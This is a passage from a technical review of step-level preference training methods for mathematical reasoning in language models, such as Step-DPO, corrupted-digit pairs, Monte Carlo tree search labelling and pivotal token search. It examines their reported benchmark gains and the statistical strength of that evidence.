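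The gains on MATH range from 1.0 to 3.0 points. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points, so the smallest gains are weak evidence on their own. But all six models improved, as did two models that their developers had already trained further, and eight gains out of eight are unlikely to be due to chance. Of those two, DeepSeekMath-RL, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 51.7% to 53.2%, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct rose from 69.4% to 70.8%.

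Larger models tended to gain more from step-level preference training. Lai and colleagues suggest that these models have abilities that supervised training leaves unused. Stronger models may also gain more because they can correct more of their own errors and learn from harder ones, but this would apply only if each model generated its own pairs.

Results on harder problems are mixed. The two 72-billion-parameter models gained 2.8 and 3.1 points on Odyssey-MATH, a set of competition-level problems. On AIME 2024, one model went from one correct answer to three and the other from five to four, but the test's 30 problems are too few to support any conclusion.

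### The comparison with whole-answer DPO

These gains compare Step-DPO with no further training at all. For a comparison with whole-answer DPO, Lai and colleagues trained two of the models on 5,000 pairs of each kind and measured accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Before | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

For the smaller model, Step-DPO leads by 0.8 points, or 40 problems. If the two results came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point. Both models were tested on the same problems, so the comparison is more precise, by an amount that depends on how often only one of them succeeds. If that happens on 500 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ problems, and a lead of 40 is suggestive at best. The 72B model's lead of 80 problems would be more than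 three standard errors.

Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. The 7B result is therefore weak evidence, and the 72B result is fairly good evidence about one pair of trained models.

Doubling the data added little. With all 10,000 pairs, the 7B model stayed at 55.8% and the 72B model rose from 64.1% to 64.7%.

Step-level training also gets more information from the same number of pairs, because each pair includes the location of the first error, which a person or GPT-4 had to find. Step-DPO changes both the pairs, which share a prefix, and the loss, which stops after one step. The experiments with artificial errors described below help to separate the effects of these two changes.

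### Steps written by another model

Lai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write the corrected steps. Qwen2-7B reached 55.1% on MATH with these pairs and 55.8% with self-generated corrections. The difference is 35 problems, again from single training runs, so the experiment alone is weak evidence, though there are good reasons to expect such a difference.

Lai and colleagues point out that the model being trained gives GPT-4's wording a low probability. For example, if the model gives each token of its own 60-token correction a probability of 0.8, the correction's log-probability is $60 \log 0.8 \approx -13.4$. If it gives each token of a GPT-4 version of the same length a probability of 0.5, the total is $-41.6$. DPO's loss does not penalize this gap, because it counts only changes since training began.

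Suppose the log-probability of GPT-4's step rises by 10 while that of the dispreferred step stays the same. With $\beta = 0.4$, the factor in the gradient falls from 0.200 to 0.007, so learning from this pair almost stops. GPT-4's step now has a log-probability of $-31.6$, which still makes it about 80 million times less likely than the model's own correction was at the start. The loss on this pair can therefore become small while the model remains very unlikely to write GPT-4's step. Some of what the model learns may carry over to other wordings, but the loss does not ensure this.

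GPT-4's steps also differ from the model's in wording, layout and length, regardless of the mathematics. If GPT-4 writes every preferred step and the model writes every dispreferred one, the model can lower the loss by shifting towards GPT-4's style without learning anything about the errors. This is less of a problem when one model writes both steps, because their style is then mostly the same. The theorem in *GPO* does not cover GPT-4's corrections either, because it assumes that the reference model writes both steps.

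Foreign steps have the advantage that they can correct errors the model never corrects itself. They can also work when both sides of the pair are foreign. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) ran Step-DPO on seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the 10,000 pairs that Lai and colleagues had published. Four of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B, came out after the dataset, so they cannot have written its steps, yet they gained 0.5 to 1.4 points on MATH. The three older models gained 0.1 to 1.4 points. The preferred and dispreferred steps in these pairs come from the same source, so a model can't use style to tell them apart.

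### Errors induced from a chosen step

*Full-Step-DPO* criticizes Step-DPO for relying heavily on people or GPT-4 to locate errors. Researchers can avoid this by starting from a correct solution and causing the model to make an error after a known point. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this by raising the model's sampling temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's token probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often and the model makes more mistakes. For example, if one token has a probability of 10% and its only competitor has 90%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the 10% to about 17%.

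The procedure takes a solution with the right final answer and cuts it after a randomly chosen step. The model then writes new endings until one reaches a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because starting at a high temperature sometimes produced garbled text. The original ending is the preferred continuation, and the wrong ending is the dispreferred one. The DPO loss covers everything after the cut.

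Final answers are the only check on correctness. This seems good enough for the preferred side: Lu and colleagues inspected 87 correct solutions and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. A wrong final answer is less informative because it shows that an error occurred after the cut, but not where. If the model goes wrong three steps after the cut, training still disfavours the sound steps before the error.

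Lu and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary whole-answer pairs. They compared training on this mixture with DPO on the whole-answer pairs alone and with DPO on a larger set of whole-answer pairs, about the size of the mixture. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO, smaller set | DPO, equal-sized set | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own fine-tuning | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
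| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO also scored highest on GSM8K for all four models, beating the equal-sized set by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and on three Chinese benchmarks for the 20-billion-parameter model. The results consistently favor it, but only two of its four leads on MATH are large. One of these, for MathCoder, is large in good part because extra whole-answer pairs lowered the baseline's accuracy from 42.9% to 41.1%, and the lead over the smaller set is only 0.4 points.

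These pairs share an opening and run to the end of the answer, so the experiment tests the effect of the shared opening without Step-DPO's early cut-off. The experiment also changes the kind of error, because the wrong endings are sampled at a higher temperature than the wrong solutions in ordinary pairs. Sampling the wrong endings at normal temperature would separate these two effects.

Lu and colleagues also coloured the tokens of two faulty solutions by implicit reward. One solution had turned "4 less than a dozen" into $4 \times (12-4)$, and this expression stood out in their model's colouring but not in the DPO model's. According to the caption, though, darker colours mean *higher* reward, which would imply that training had made the error more likely. The caption may have the scale reversed, but even then two examples can only illustrate the claim.

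### Corrupted digits and other models' mistakes

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) creates errors without any search. It takes the solutions that accompany the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K and uses each step in turn as the preferred continuation. To make the dispreferred one, a program replaces every digit in the step with a random digit. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solution's first step, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May", becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". The program skips steps that contain no digits.

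In Lahlou and colleagues' other method, a weaker language model writes the next step, but that step is often correct. For Natalia's problem, Llama-2-7B-chat correctly wrote that she sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, "which is 24 clips". The method would still mark this step as dispreferred, so they corrupted the digits in the weaker model's steps as well.

They first trained Falcon2-11B on the correct steps and then applied DPO with different kinds of dispreferred step. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

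| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 54.66 |
| Supervised training only | 55.43 |
| Then DPO, correct step with random digits | 58.91 |
| Then DPO, three such corruptions per step | 59.29 |
| Then DPO, Gemma-2B's step with random digits | 53.68 |
| Then DPO, Llama-7B's step with random digits | 56.10 |
| Then DPO, step from the DPO-trained Falcon2-11B with random digits | 55.65 |

Replacing the digits in the original sentence with random ones worked best, although the results look little like real mistakes. The altered step in Natalia's problem wrongly gives 32/4 as 19, and 32 appears nowhere in the problem. The method probably worked because both versions of the step contain the same words, so the model can lower the loss only by learning from the numbers. When another model writes the dispreferred step, the wording differs too, and the model being trained can lower the loss just by preferring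 the style of GSM8K's solutions. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that larger models supply more useful mistakes, but on GSM8K the steps from Falcon2-11B worked no better than those from Llama-7B.

Training with random digits also raised accuracy on AQuA from 31.5% to 35.0%, a gain of nine questions out of 254, or slightly more than one standard error. Accuracy did not improve on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that involve little arithmetic. This pattern is consistent with the pairs mainly teaching the model to handle numbers carefully.

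The preferred steps here come from the dataset rather than from the model. Supervised training on these steps before DPO makes the model more likely to generate them, which reduces the problem that Lai and colleagues describe.

### One step or the rest of the answer

Lahlou and colleagues tested whether the loss should stop after the corrupted step. They compared single-step pairs with longer pairs, in which the preferred continuation is the rest of the correct solution and the dispreferred one is the same except that its first step is corrupted. GSM8K accuracy was 58.30% with single-step pairs and 57.01% with longer pairs.

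The result fits Pal and colleagues' explanation of likelihood displacement, in which training makes the identical text after a difference less likely in both continuations. Cutting the pair after one step avoids this.

The evidence is weak, though, because the difference is 17 of 1,319 problems and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The main results list 58.91% for what appears to be the same single-step method, so almost half the effect could disappear between runs. Lahlou and colleagues also chose their training settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, using single-step pairs, which may have favoured the shorter version. Putting three worked examples before each prefix during training had a far larger effect, lowering accuracy to 50.11%, below that of the untrained model.

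The longer pairs are also artificial. After writing that Natalia sold 19 clips in May, a model would normally use 19 in later steps, but here the solution continues as if the number were 24. In Lu and colleagues' wrong endings, later steps do follow from the error. The ablation therefore doesn't establish how much of a natural wrong ending the loss should include.

### Prefixes that already contain a mistake

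The pairs described so far all have a prefix that is correct, or that their makers believe is correct. But a model that solves 55% of MATH makes a wrong step in nearly all of the other 45%. After that step, it is continuing from a kind of prefix that its preference training never included. Training on better next steps may make these prefixes rarer, but it gives the model no direct practice in recovering from an error.

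*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* makes this objection and proposes Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO), which adds a second training stage after ordinary Step-DPO. This stage uses new pairs built from the dataset of Lai and colleagues. In each new pair, the original dispreferred step becomes part of the prefix, and the next step of the failed solution becomes the dispreferred continuation. The preferred continuation is a phrase such as "Wait" or "There is a mistake", followed by the original preferred step.

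In the congruence problem, the prefix would then include the false result 30. The dispreferred step would be "So $x \equiv 30 \pmod{12}$". In the preferred step, the model would note a mistake and redo the division to get 3. The label now depends on whether the model corrects the earlier error, not on whether the step follows from the previous line, since the dispreferred step does follow.

This conversion yields 8,416 pairs without any new labelling. In a variant called SFS-DPO-R, GPT-4o also writes an explanation of the error, which goes between the announcement and the corrected step. The researchers tested both versions on the same seven models as before. The table shows the average gains over the starting models, in percentage points.

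| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| SFS-DPO | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| SFS-DPO-R | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On MATH, the recovery pairs added 0.2 points to the gain from Step-DPO, or 0.5 with GPT-4o's explanations. These differences are small but probably not due to chance alone. Across MATH and GSM8K, one-sided tests at the 5% level favoured SFS-DPO over Step-DPO in 6 of 14 comparisons and SFS-DPO-R over Step-DPO in 9 of 14. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in each set. The larger lead on OCWCourses, a set of 272 university problems, comes mostly from two of the seven models.

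The comparison doesn't show that recovery itself caused the improvement, because SFS-DPO adds roughly 4,200 updates to a model that has already finished Step-DPO. A fairer test would give the baseline the same amount of extra training on ordinary step-level pairs.

An ablation with two versions of Qwen2-7B reveals more about the two kinds of pair. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH, then on GSM8K.

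| Training | Fine-tuned Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 87.6 | 55.7 / 85.0 |
| Pairs with correct prefixes only (Step-DPO) | 55.3 / 87.6 | 57.1 / 86.2 |
| Recovery pairs only | 53.1 / 87.3 | 53.1 / 85.6 |
| Both kinds mixed together | 53.3 / 84.1 | 56.9 / 86.4 |
| Correct prefixes first, then recovery (SFS-DPO) | 55.6 / 87.9 | 58.6 / 86.6 |

Training on recovery pairs alone left both models less accurate on MATH than they were without preference training. The paper prints a drop of 4.1 points beside the second 53.1, which would make the figure 54.5, still below the starting accuracy. The researchers infer that a model needs sound step-level reasoning before it can learn to correct itself.

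The data may also be partly responsible. In every recovery pair, the prefix contains a mistake and the preferred continuation says there is one. No pair penalises the model for interrupting a correct solution, so it can lower the loss by announcing mistakes everywhere. Adding pairs in which an ordinary next step is preferred to a needless "Wait" after a correct prefix would penalise these interruptions.

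Even after training, the models missed most of their errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 33.2% of its wrong steps with SFS-DPO and 35.9% with SFS-DPO-R. With two earlier self-correction methods, LEMMA and S²R, the same model flagged more of its wrong steps (49.9% and 54.6%) but solved fewer MATH problems (48.5% and 48.7%) than with SFS-DPO (51.0%). It solved 50.4% before any of this training, so flagging more errors did not lead to more correct answers.

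It is harder to tell how well the corrections work. The paper defines its self-correction rate as the share of right answers among solutions in which the model corrects itself, but then discusses the rate as if it measured how often corrections occur. The rate rose for five of the seven models after SFS-DPO and fell for the other two, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A program detects corrections by searching for phrases used in the training pairs, so it can miss corrections that are worded differently.

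A right answer after a correction doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In one printed example, the problem is to find the maximum of $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$ when the four numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1. The model first answers 1/4, then writes that the previous step is incorrect and changes its answer to 1, which is right. It justifies the 1 as an upper bound from the inequality between the quadratic and arithmetic means, but that inequality gives only a lower bound, 1/4. The paper presents this as a case of the model identifying its mistake and revising its reasoning.

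## How are pairs labelled by sampling and tree search?

Building pairs from a model's mistakes requires someone to find the first wrong step. Sampling can replace that judgment. A program has a model finish the solution several times from each candidate step, checks the final answers of these completions, called rollouts, and prefers the step with the higher success rate. The label therefore reflects that model's chance of reaching a correct answer from each step.

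### Counting successful rollouts

*Soft estimation* and *hard estimation* turn rollouts into a score in different ways. In the notation of *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), with $K$ rollouts whose final answers are $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and a correct answer $a^*$, they are

$$\hat y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad \hat y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*).$$

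The soft score is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard score is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the finisher succeeds 50% of the time after step A and 70% of the time after step B. With eight rollouts each, hard estimation gives both steps a 1 in 99.6% of cases, so it almost never ranks one above the other. Soft estimation ranks B higher 72% of the time, ranks A higher about 14% of the time, and ties them the other 14%. The estimated difference has a standard error of 0.24, larger than the true difference of 0.2.

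A trainer can reduce these errors by running more rollouts or by discarding pairs whose scores are close. The table compares the two methods for steps A and B, assuming 300 tokens per rollout, with ties dropped in all cases.

| Rollouts per step | Pairs kept if | Share of pairs kept | Kept pairs in the wrong order | Tokens per kept pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | scores differ | 86% | 16% | 5,600 |
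| 16 | scores differ | 93% | 9% | 10,400 |
| 32 | scores differ | 97% | 4% | 19,700 |
| 8 | one step has at least 3 more successes | 34% | 5% | 14,000 |

The minimum gap is nearly as accurate as using 32 rollouts, with about 70% of the tokens, but it needs far more candidate pairs. It also accepts many pairs in which neither step is better. If both steps succeed half the time, one gets at least three more successes than the other in 21% of cases. If half the pairs in a collection were like this and half were like A and B, 38% of the pairs that pass would compare equally good steps.

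Picking the best and worst of several candidates exaggerates differences further. If five steps each succeed half the time and each is scored with eight rollouts, the highest and lowest scores differ by about 0.4 on average.

### Errors that more rollouts leave in place

*SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up such labels, attributes most misjudged steps to the limitations of the model that finishes the solutions. Additional rollouts measure that model's success rate more precisely, but they don't make the success rate a better measure of whether a step is valid.

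Hard estimation labels a step positive if any rollout reaches the correct answer, so more rollouts can make the labels less accurate. If the finisher recovers from an invalid step 5% of the time, that step has a 34% chance of a positive label with 8 rollouts and an 81% chance with 32.

Positive labels are least reliable when they rest on few successes. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models for problems that include images, derives this from a model of the labelling process in which the effective noise in a positive label falls steadily as the share of successful rollouts rises. The same caution applies to pairs. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, eight rollouts from each will produce one success for one step and none for the other about a third of the time. A pair with scores of 7/8 and 0/8 is much more reliable.

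### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain rollouts use the same amount of sampling for every candidate and discard the text they generate. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the text in a tree, where each node is a prefix and each branch is a step, and samples more from branches that look promising. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) uses this search to label pairs for step-level DPO. The approach was inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which trains on the results of its own searches.

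Each pass of the search starts at the current prefix and works down the tree. At a prefix $h$, the program selects the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\; p(a\mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is the current estimate of the step's value, $N(h)$ counts the visits to the prefix, and $N(h,a)$ counts the visits to the prefix extended by the step. The factor $p(a\mid h)$ is the policy's probability for the step, divided by a power of the step's length to discourage long chains. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

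Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited a prefix four times. One step has a value of 0.5, three visits and $p = 0.2$, so it scores $0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 2/4 = 0.6$. Another step has a value of 0, no visits and $p = 0.5$, so it scores $0 + 0.5 \cdot 2/1 = 1$. The search tries the second step next, although the first has the higher value.

When the search reaches a leaf, the policy generates new candidate steps there, and the program continues until a solution ends or reaches the length limit. It scores every prefix by

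$$R(h) = O(h) + C(h).$$

The outcome check $O$ is 1 for a finished solution with the right answer, −1 for a finished solution with a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished solution. The self-evaluation $C$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the option "correct" when asked whether the solution is heading in the right direction. A step's immediate reward is the change it makes to the score $R$, $r(h,a) = R(h,a) - R(h)$, where $(h,a)$ is the prefix $h$ extended by the step $a$.

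The program then works back up the tree. With $V$ for the value of a prefix and $\gamma$ for a discount on later rewards, it updates

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow r(h,a) + \gamma V(h,a), \qquad V(h) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(h,a)\,Q(h,a)}{\sum_a N(h,a)},$$

and adds one to the visit counts along the path.

Take a prefix with a self-evaluation of 0.5 and two candidate steps. After the first step the self-evaluation is 0.6, and the solution then ends correctly with a self-evaluation of 0.8, for a final score of 1.8. After the second it is 0.4, and the solution ends wrongly with a self-evaluation of 0.7, for a final score of −0.3. Without discounting, the values are

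$$(0.6 - 0.5) + (1.8 - 0.6) = 1.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.4 - 0.5) + (-0.3 - 0.4) = -0.8.$$

The intermediate self-evaluations, 0.6 and 0.4, cancel out. So if $\gamma = 1$, self-evaluation in the middle of a solution affects where the search goes, but the value of a completed path depends only on its final score. Intermediate self-evaluation matters more for a candidate that no pass has followed to the end, because it is then the only evidence available.

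### From the tree to a pair

At each depth of the tree, Xie and colleagues pick one parent prefix and pair its highest-value child with its lowest-value child. They choose the parent based on the product of its visit count and the range of its children's visit counts, which favours prefixes that the search visited often and whose children it visited unevenly. A tree of depth $T$ yields $T$ pairs.

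In one of their trees, the question is how many oxygen molecules are needed to balance the equation for burning methane. At the last step, the preferred continuation has a value of 0.71 and the dispreferred one has a value of −0.45. The policy had given them nearly equal probabilities, 0.380 and 0.388, so the distinction here came from the search.

The searches were small. For arithmetic, the program considered five candidates for the first step and three for each later step, to a maximum depth of four, with five search passes per step. That averages one visit per candidate first step, so many of the values must be based on a single completed solution. Even so, searching one problem took about two minutes. One run through all 24,000 problems would have taken about 30 days on an A100 graphics processor, but accuracy usually levelled off after about 30% of the data.

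Self-evaluation is less independent than its name suggests, because the evaluation prompt includes the correct answer as an example. Xie and colleagues measured how well the score separates right solutions from wrong ones by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. With the answer in the prompt, the AUC was 74.7% on GSM8K and 76.6% on MATH. Without it, the AUC fell to 62.0% on GSM8K and to 48.1% on MATH, which is about chance.

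Most of the gain from search comes from the outcome check. On GSM8K, the untrained policy solved 75.9% of problems by always choosing the most likely token. Search with the outcome check alone found a right answer for 84.4%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8%. These searches use the known answers, so the figures show how often search can supply a good preferred step, not how well the policy would do on its own.

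### Label smoothing by visit counts

Because they expected wrong labels, Xie and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with a smoothed version. Write $g$ for the log-ratio gap between the preferred and dispreferred steps, and $N_w$ and $N_l$ for their visit counts. The loss for one pair is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta g) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta g), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1} = \frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}.$$

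With $\alpha$ as the assumed probability that the label is wrong, the target gap is

$$g = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{N_w}{N_l}.$$

If the search visited the preferred step four times and the dispreferred one once, $\alpha$ is 0.2. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is $10\log 4 \approx 13.9$, so the odds of the preferred step would have to grow about a million times, and training may stop long before that.

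This smoothing assumes that the search visits a step more often when there is stronger evidence that the step is good. That is plausible after a long search, because the search favours steps with high values. After five passes, the counts still depend heavily on the probability the policy assigned to each step. If the counts are equal, $\alpha$ is one half and the target gap is zero, so training on the pair favours neither step, even if one always succeeded and the other always failed. If the dispreferred step has more visits, the target is negative and training favours that step, even though the search gave it a lower value.

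The ratio also doesn't reflect the total number of visits. Counts of 4 and 1 give the same $\alpha$ as counts of 400 and 100, although the larger counts give far more accurate estimates of both values. A smoothing weight based on the estimated standard error of $Q$ would avoid this, but the standard error would be hard to estimate after only a few visits.

### Data from an old policy or the current one

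A trainer can build all the pairs once with the starting model, or rebuild them as the policy changes. Xie and colleagues call the first approach offline and the second online, and prove a theorem about each.

In their setting, a prompt has one best answer $y^*$ and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, a sampling policy draws two different answers, and $y^*$ wins whenever it is drawn. Training then brings the DPO loss on every pair to exactly zero. The setting describes complete answers, but the argument applies equally to the possible steps after one prefix.

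The first theorem concerns a fixed sampling policy that draws two answers in each of $M$ rounds. Suppose each draw gives some bad answer $\bar y$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while the policy in training gives $\bar y$ a probability of at least $c$ in some round. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon M$, some policy has zero loss but gives the best answer a probability of at most $1-c$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $M = 100$ and $c = 0.6$, there is at least an 80% chance that training can reach zero loss while the best answer has a probability of 0.4 or less.

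DPO can reach zero loss just by making the dispreferred answer impossible. The proof relies on this weakness, which also underlies likelihood displacement. If $\bar y$ never appears in a pair, nothing in the data pushes its probability down.

In the second theorem, the current policy draws the pairs. Once $M > n+1$, every policy with zero loss gives $y^*$ a probability of 1. Zero loss requires the dispreferred answer of each pair to have probability zero, so the policy never draws it again. Each round eliminates one worse answer until only the best remains. If probability has moved to an answer that no judge has seen, new samples from the policy will include that answer, so it gets judged.

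That is a good reason to refresh the data, but the guarantee doesn't hold in real training. There are far too many possible steps after a prefix to run $n+1$ rounds. The smoothed loss that Xie and colleagues use also cannot reach zero when $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Finally, the theorem assumes that the best answer never loses a comparison. If a noisy label made it lose once, zero loss would eliminate it permanently, even with fresh sampling.

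Partial training can also undo earlier updates. Suppose $\bar y_1$ beats $\bar y_2$ and $\bar y_2$ beats $\bar y_3$. One round lowers the probability of $\bar y_2$, and the next can raise it again when $\bar y_2$ is paired with $\bar y_3$. Xie and colleagues suggest that such cycles explain why accuracy rose and fell during their online runs, and they recommend several updates on each batch of pairs before drawing new ones.

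### Results with Mistral-7B

The main experiments started from a Mistral-7B model that had already had supervised training on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC-C and SciQ contain science questions, and CSQA tests common sense.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
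| Step-level pairs from the initial policy | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| Whole-answer pairs from the current policy | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Step-level pairs from the current policy | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |
| The same, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – | – |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 15.8 points on ARC-C, but its introduction gives that figure for SciQ. The abstract matches the results, in which accuracy rose from 60.6% to 76.4% on ARC-C and by 7.7 points on SciQ. The abstract and introduction also report 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH, but these scores come from the version that used reference solutions in its search. Without reference solutions, the method reached 80.7% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH.

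In mathematics, neither fresh data nor step-level pairs made much difference by themselves. The three methods without reference solutions scored within 1.0 point of each other on both benchmarks, and whole-answer pairs did best of the three on MATH. Better labels helped more. Adding reference solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, and accuracy on MATH rose by 2.5 points. Without them, nearly a fifth of the signals were wrong, close to the rate in the eight-rollout example.

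The differences are larger on common-sense questions. Step-level pairs beat whole-answer pairs by 11.7 points on CSQA, but by only about one point on ARC-C and SciQ. Online training, which uses current data, beat offline training, which uses old data, by 5.6 points on ARC-C and 6.3 on CSQA. But the online run used 48% of the training problems and the offline run used 19%, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data.

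Reasoning in steps did not always help. A Mistral model fine-tuned to answer CSQA directly, without writing out any reasoning, reached 79.3%, higher than every version in the table. In one example from another science benchmark, the original model correctly says that deforestation adds carbon to the atmosphere. After training, the model starts from the same fact but then infers that plant growth increases, and wrongly answers oxygen.

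### Pairs of single tokens

Tree search usually takes a line or a sentence as its unit. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, uses single tokens instead. Its method, *pivotal token search*, looks for tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct final answer.

The search begins with a complete solution and estimates the chance of success at its start and end. If the two estimates differ by at least a set threshold, the program divides the solution into segments and repeats the comparison on each. It ignores segments whose change is below the threshold and keeps dividing the others until it isolates single pivotal tokens. The prefix before a pivotal token becomes the prompt for a pair of tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Both can come from rollouts that the search has already generated.

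Halving the segments greatly reduces the sampling needed. A 512-token solution with one sharp change takes 11 estimates instead of 513. But the search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 and a later one lowers it to 0.3 again, the estimates at the two ends of the segment match and the search stops. The developers acknowledge this and state that the search finds every pivotal token if the chance of success moves almost steadily in one direction.

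They also state that the search finds *only* pivotal tokens, which is true if the estimates are exact. With eight rollouts at each point, a token that leaves a 50% chance of success unchanged would have a 45% chance of appearing to shift it by 0.2 or more. The printed illustration uses 529 completions after each token, which makes such errors negligible, but the description of the method doesn't include the number used for the training data.

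In that illustration, GPT-4o solves a MATH problem on which it initially has a 31% chance of success. Sampling the token "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, makes success likely. A later token, "(a", with a probability of 0.12, makes success uncertain again. If this solution were the preferred side of an ordinary DPO pair, training would reinforce both tokens, and it would reinforce the harmful one strongly because that token was improbable.

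Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model can either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. In another example, a physics question, the preferred continuation begins "Given the vibrational frequency" and the dispreferred one begins "Given that the potential interactions". The pair itself contains only the words "the" and "that". No judge could rank those two words by reading them, but rollouts can, because the choice between them largely determines what the model writes next.

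Single-token pairs avoid the problems of unequal length and of shared text after the difference, though likelihood displacement remains possible.

The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard ones rarely contain pivotal tokens. They built about 250,000 pairs, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. Those questions may be a weakness, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which is enough for the question to pass the filter. The search may then favor a token that merely leads to a correct guess.

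Phi-4 had one round of DPO on these pairs, then a second on about 850,000 whole-answer pairs, which GPT-4o labelled for accuracy, style and detail. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for ArenaHard, where GPT-4 judges the replies.

| Training | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 77.1 | 47.3 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| Then pivotal-token pairs | 80.5 | 53.6 | 81.6 | 66.5 |
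| Then whole-answer pairs only | 77.6 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| Then both rounds | 80.4 | 56.1 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The pivotal-token pairs accounted for nearly all of the gain on MATH, while the whole-answer pairs helped more on ArenaHard. The two sets used different questions, text sources and judges, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of token-level pairs themselves. The results still show that training on single tokens can improve complete solutions in a large production pipeline.

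### When only the order matters

Rollouts take a lot of compute when solutions run to thousands of tokens. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, reduce the compute by having a smaller model finish the solutions. This works if the smaller model's rollouts rank the steps in the same order as the larger model's would, because a pair requires only the order of two steps, not their exact chances of success.

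One system divides reasoning between a planner and an executor. The planner writes a short description of the next step, including its subgoal, and the executor writes the step in full. A small separate model then summarises the result for the planner. The executor is an ordinary language model, and the planner is the same model with a small set of extra weights switched on. Both first go through supervised training on about 80,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then learn from step-level pairs. The planner learns from pairs of descriptions, and the executor from pairs of written steps.

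To label a pair, the program estimates the chance of success $\hat g$ after each candidate and keeps the pair if

$$\log \hat g(h,a_w) - \log \hat g(h,a_l) > 0.4.$$

The preferred step's estimated chance of success must therefore be about 1.5 times that of the other step. The estimates come from *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which weights each rollout. The weight corrects for differences between the small model and the base model and includes a learned critic's ratings. When the two models are similar, the corrections are small and the final answer has the most influence, so the estimate is close to the unweighted share of successful rollouts.

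On that simplification, with the eight rollouts that Xiong and colleagues use, the threshold keeps 53% of pairs for steps A and B from the earlier example, and 9% of those are in the wrong order. That is about as accurate as 16 rollouts with no threshold, and takes slightly less compute. But a ratio is a weak test when success is rare, because one success against none passes while eight against six fails. Two steps that each have a 10% chance of success would pass 64% of the time, although neither is better.

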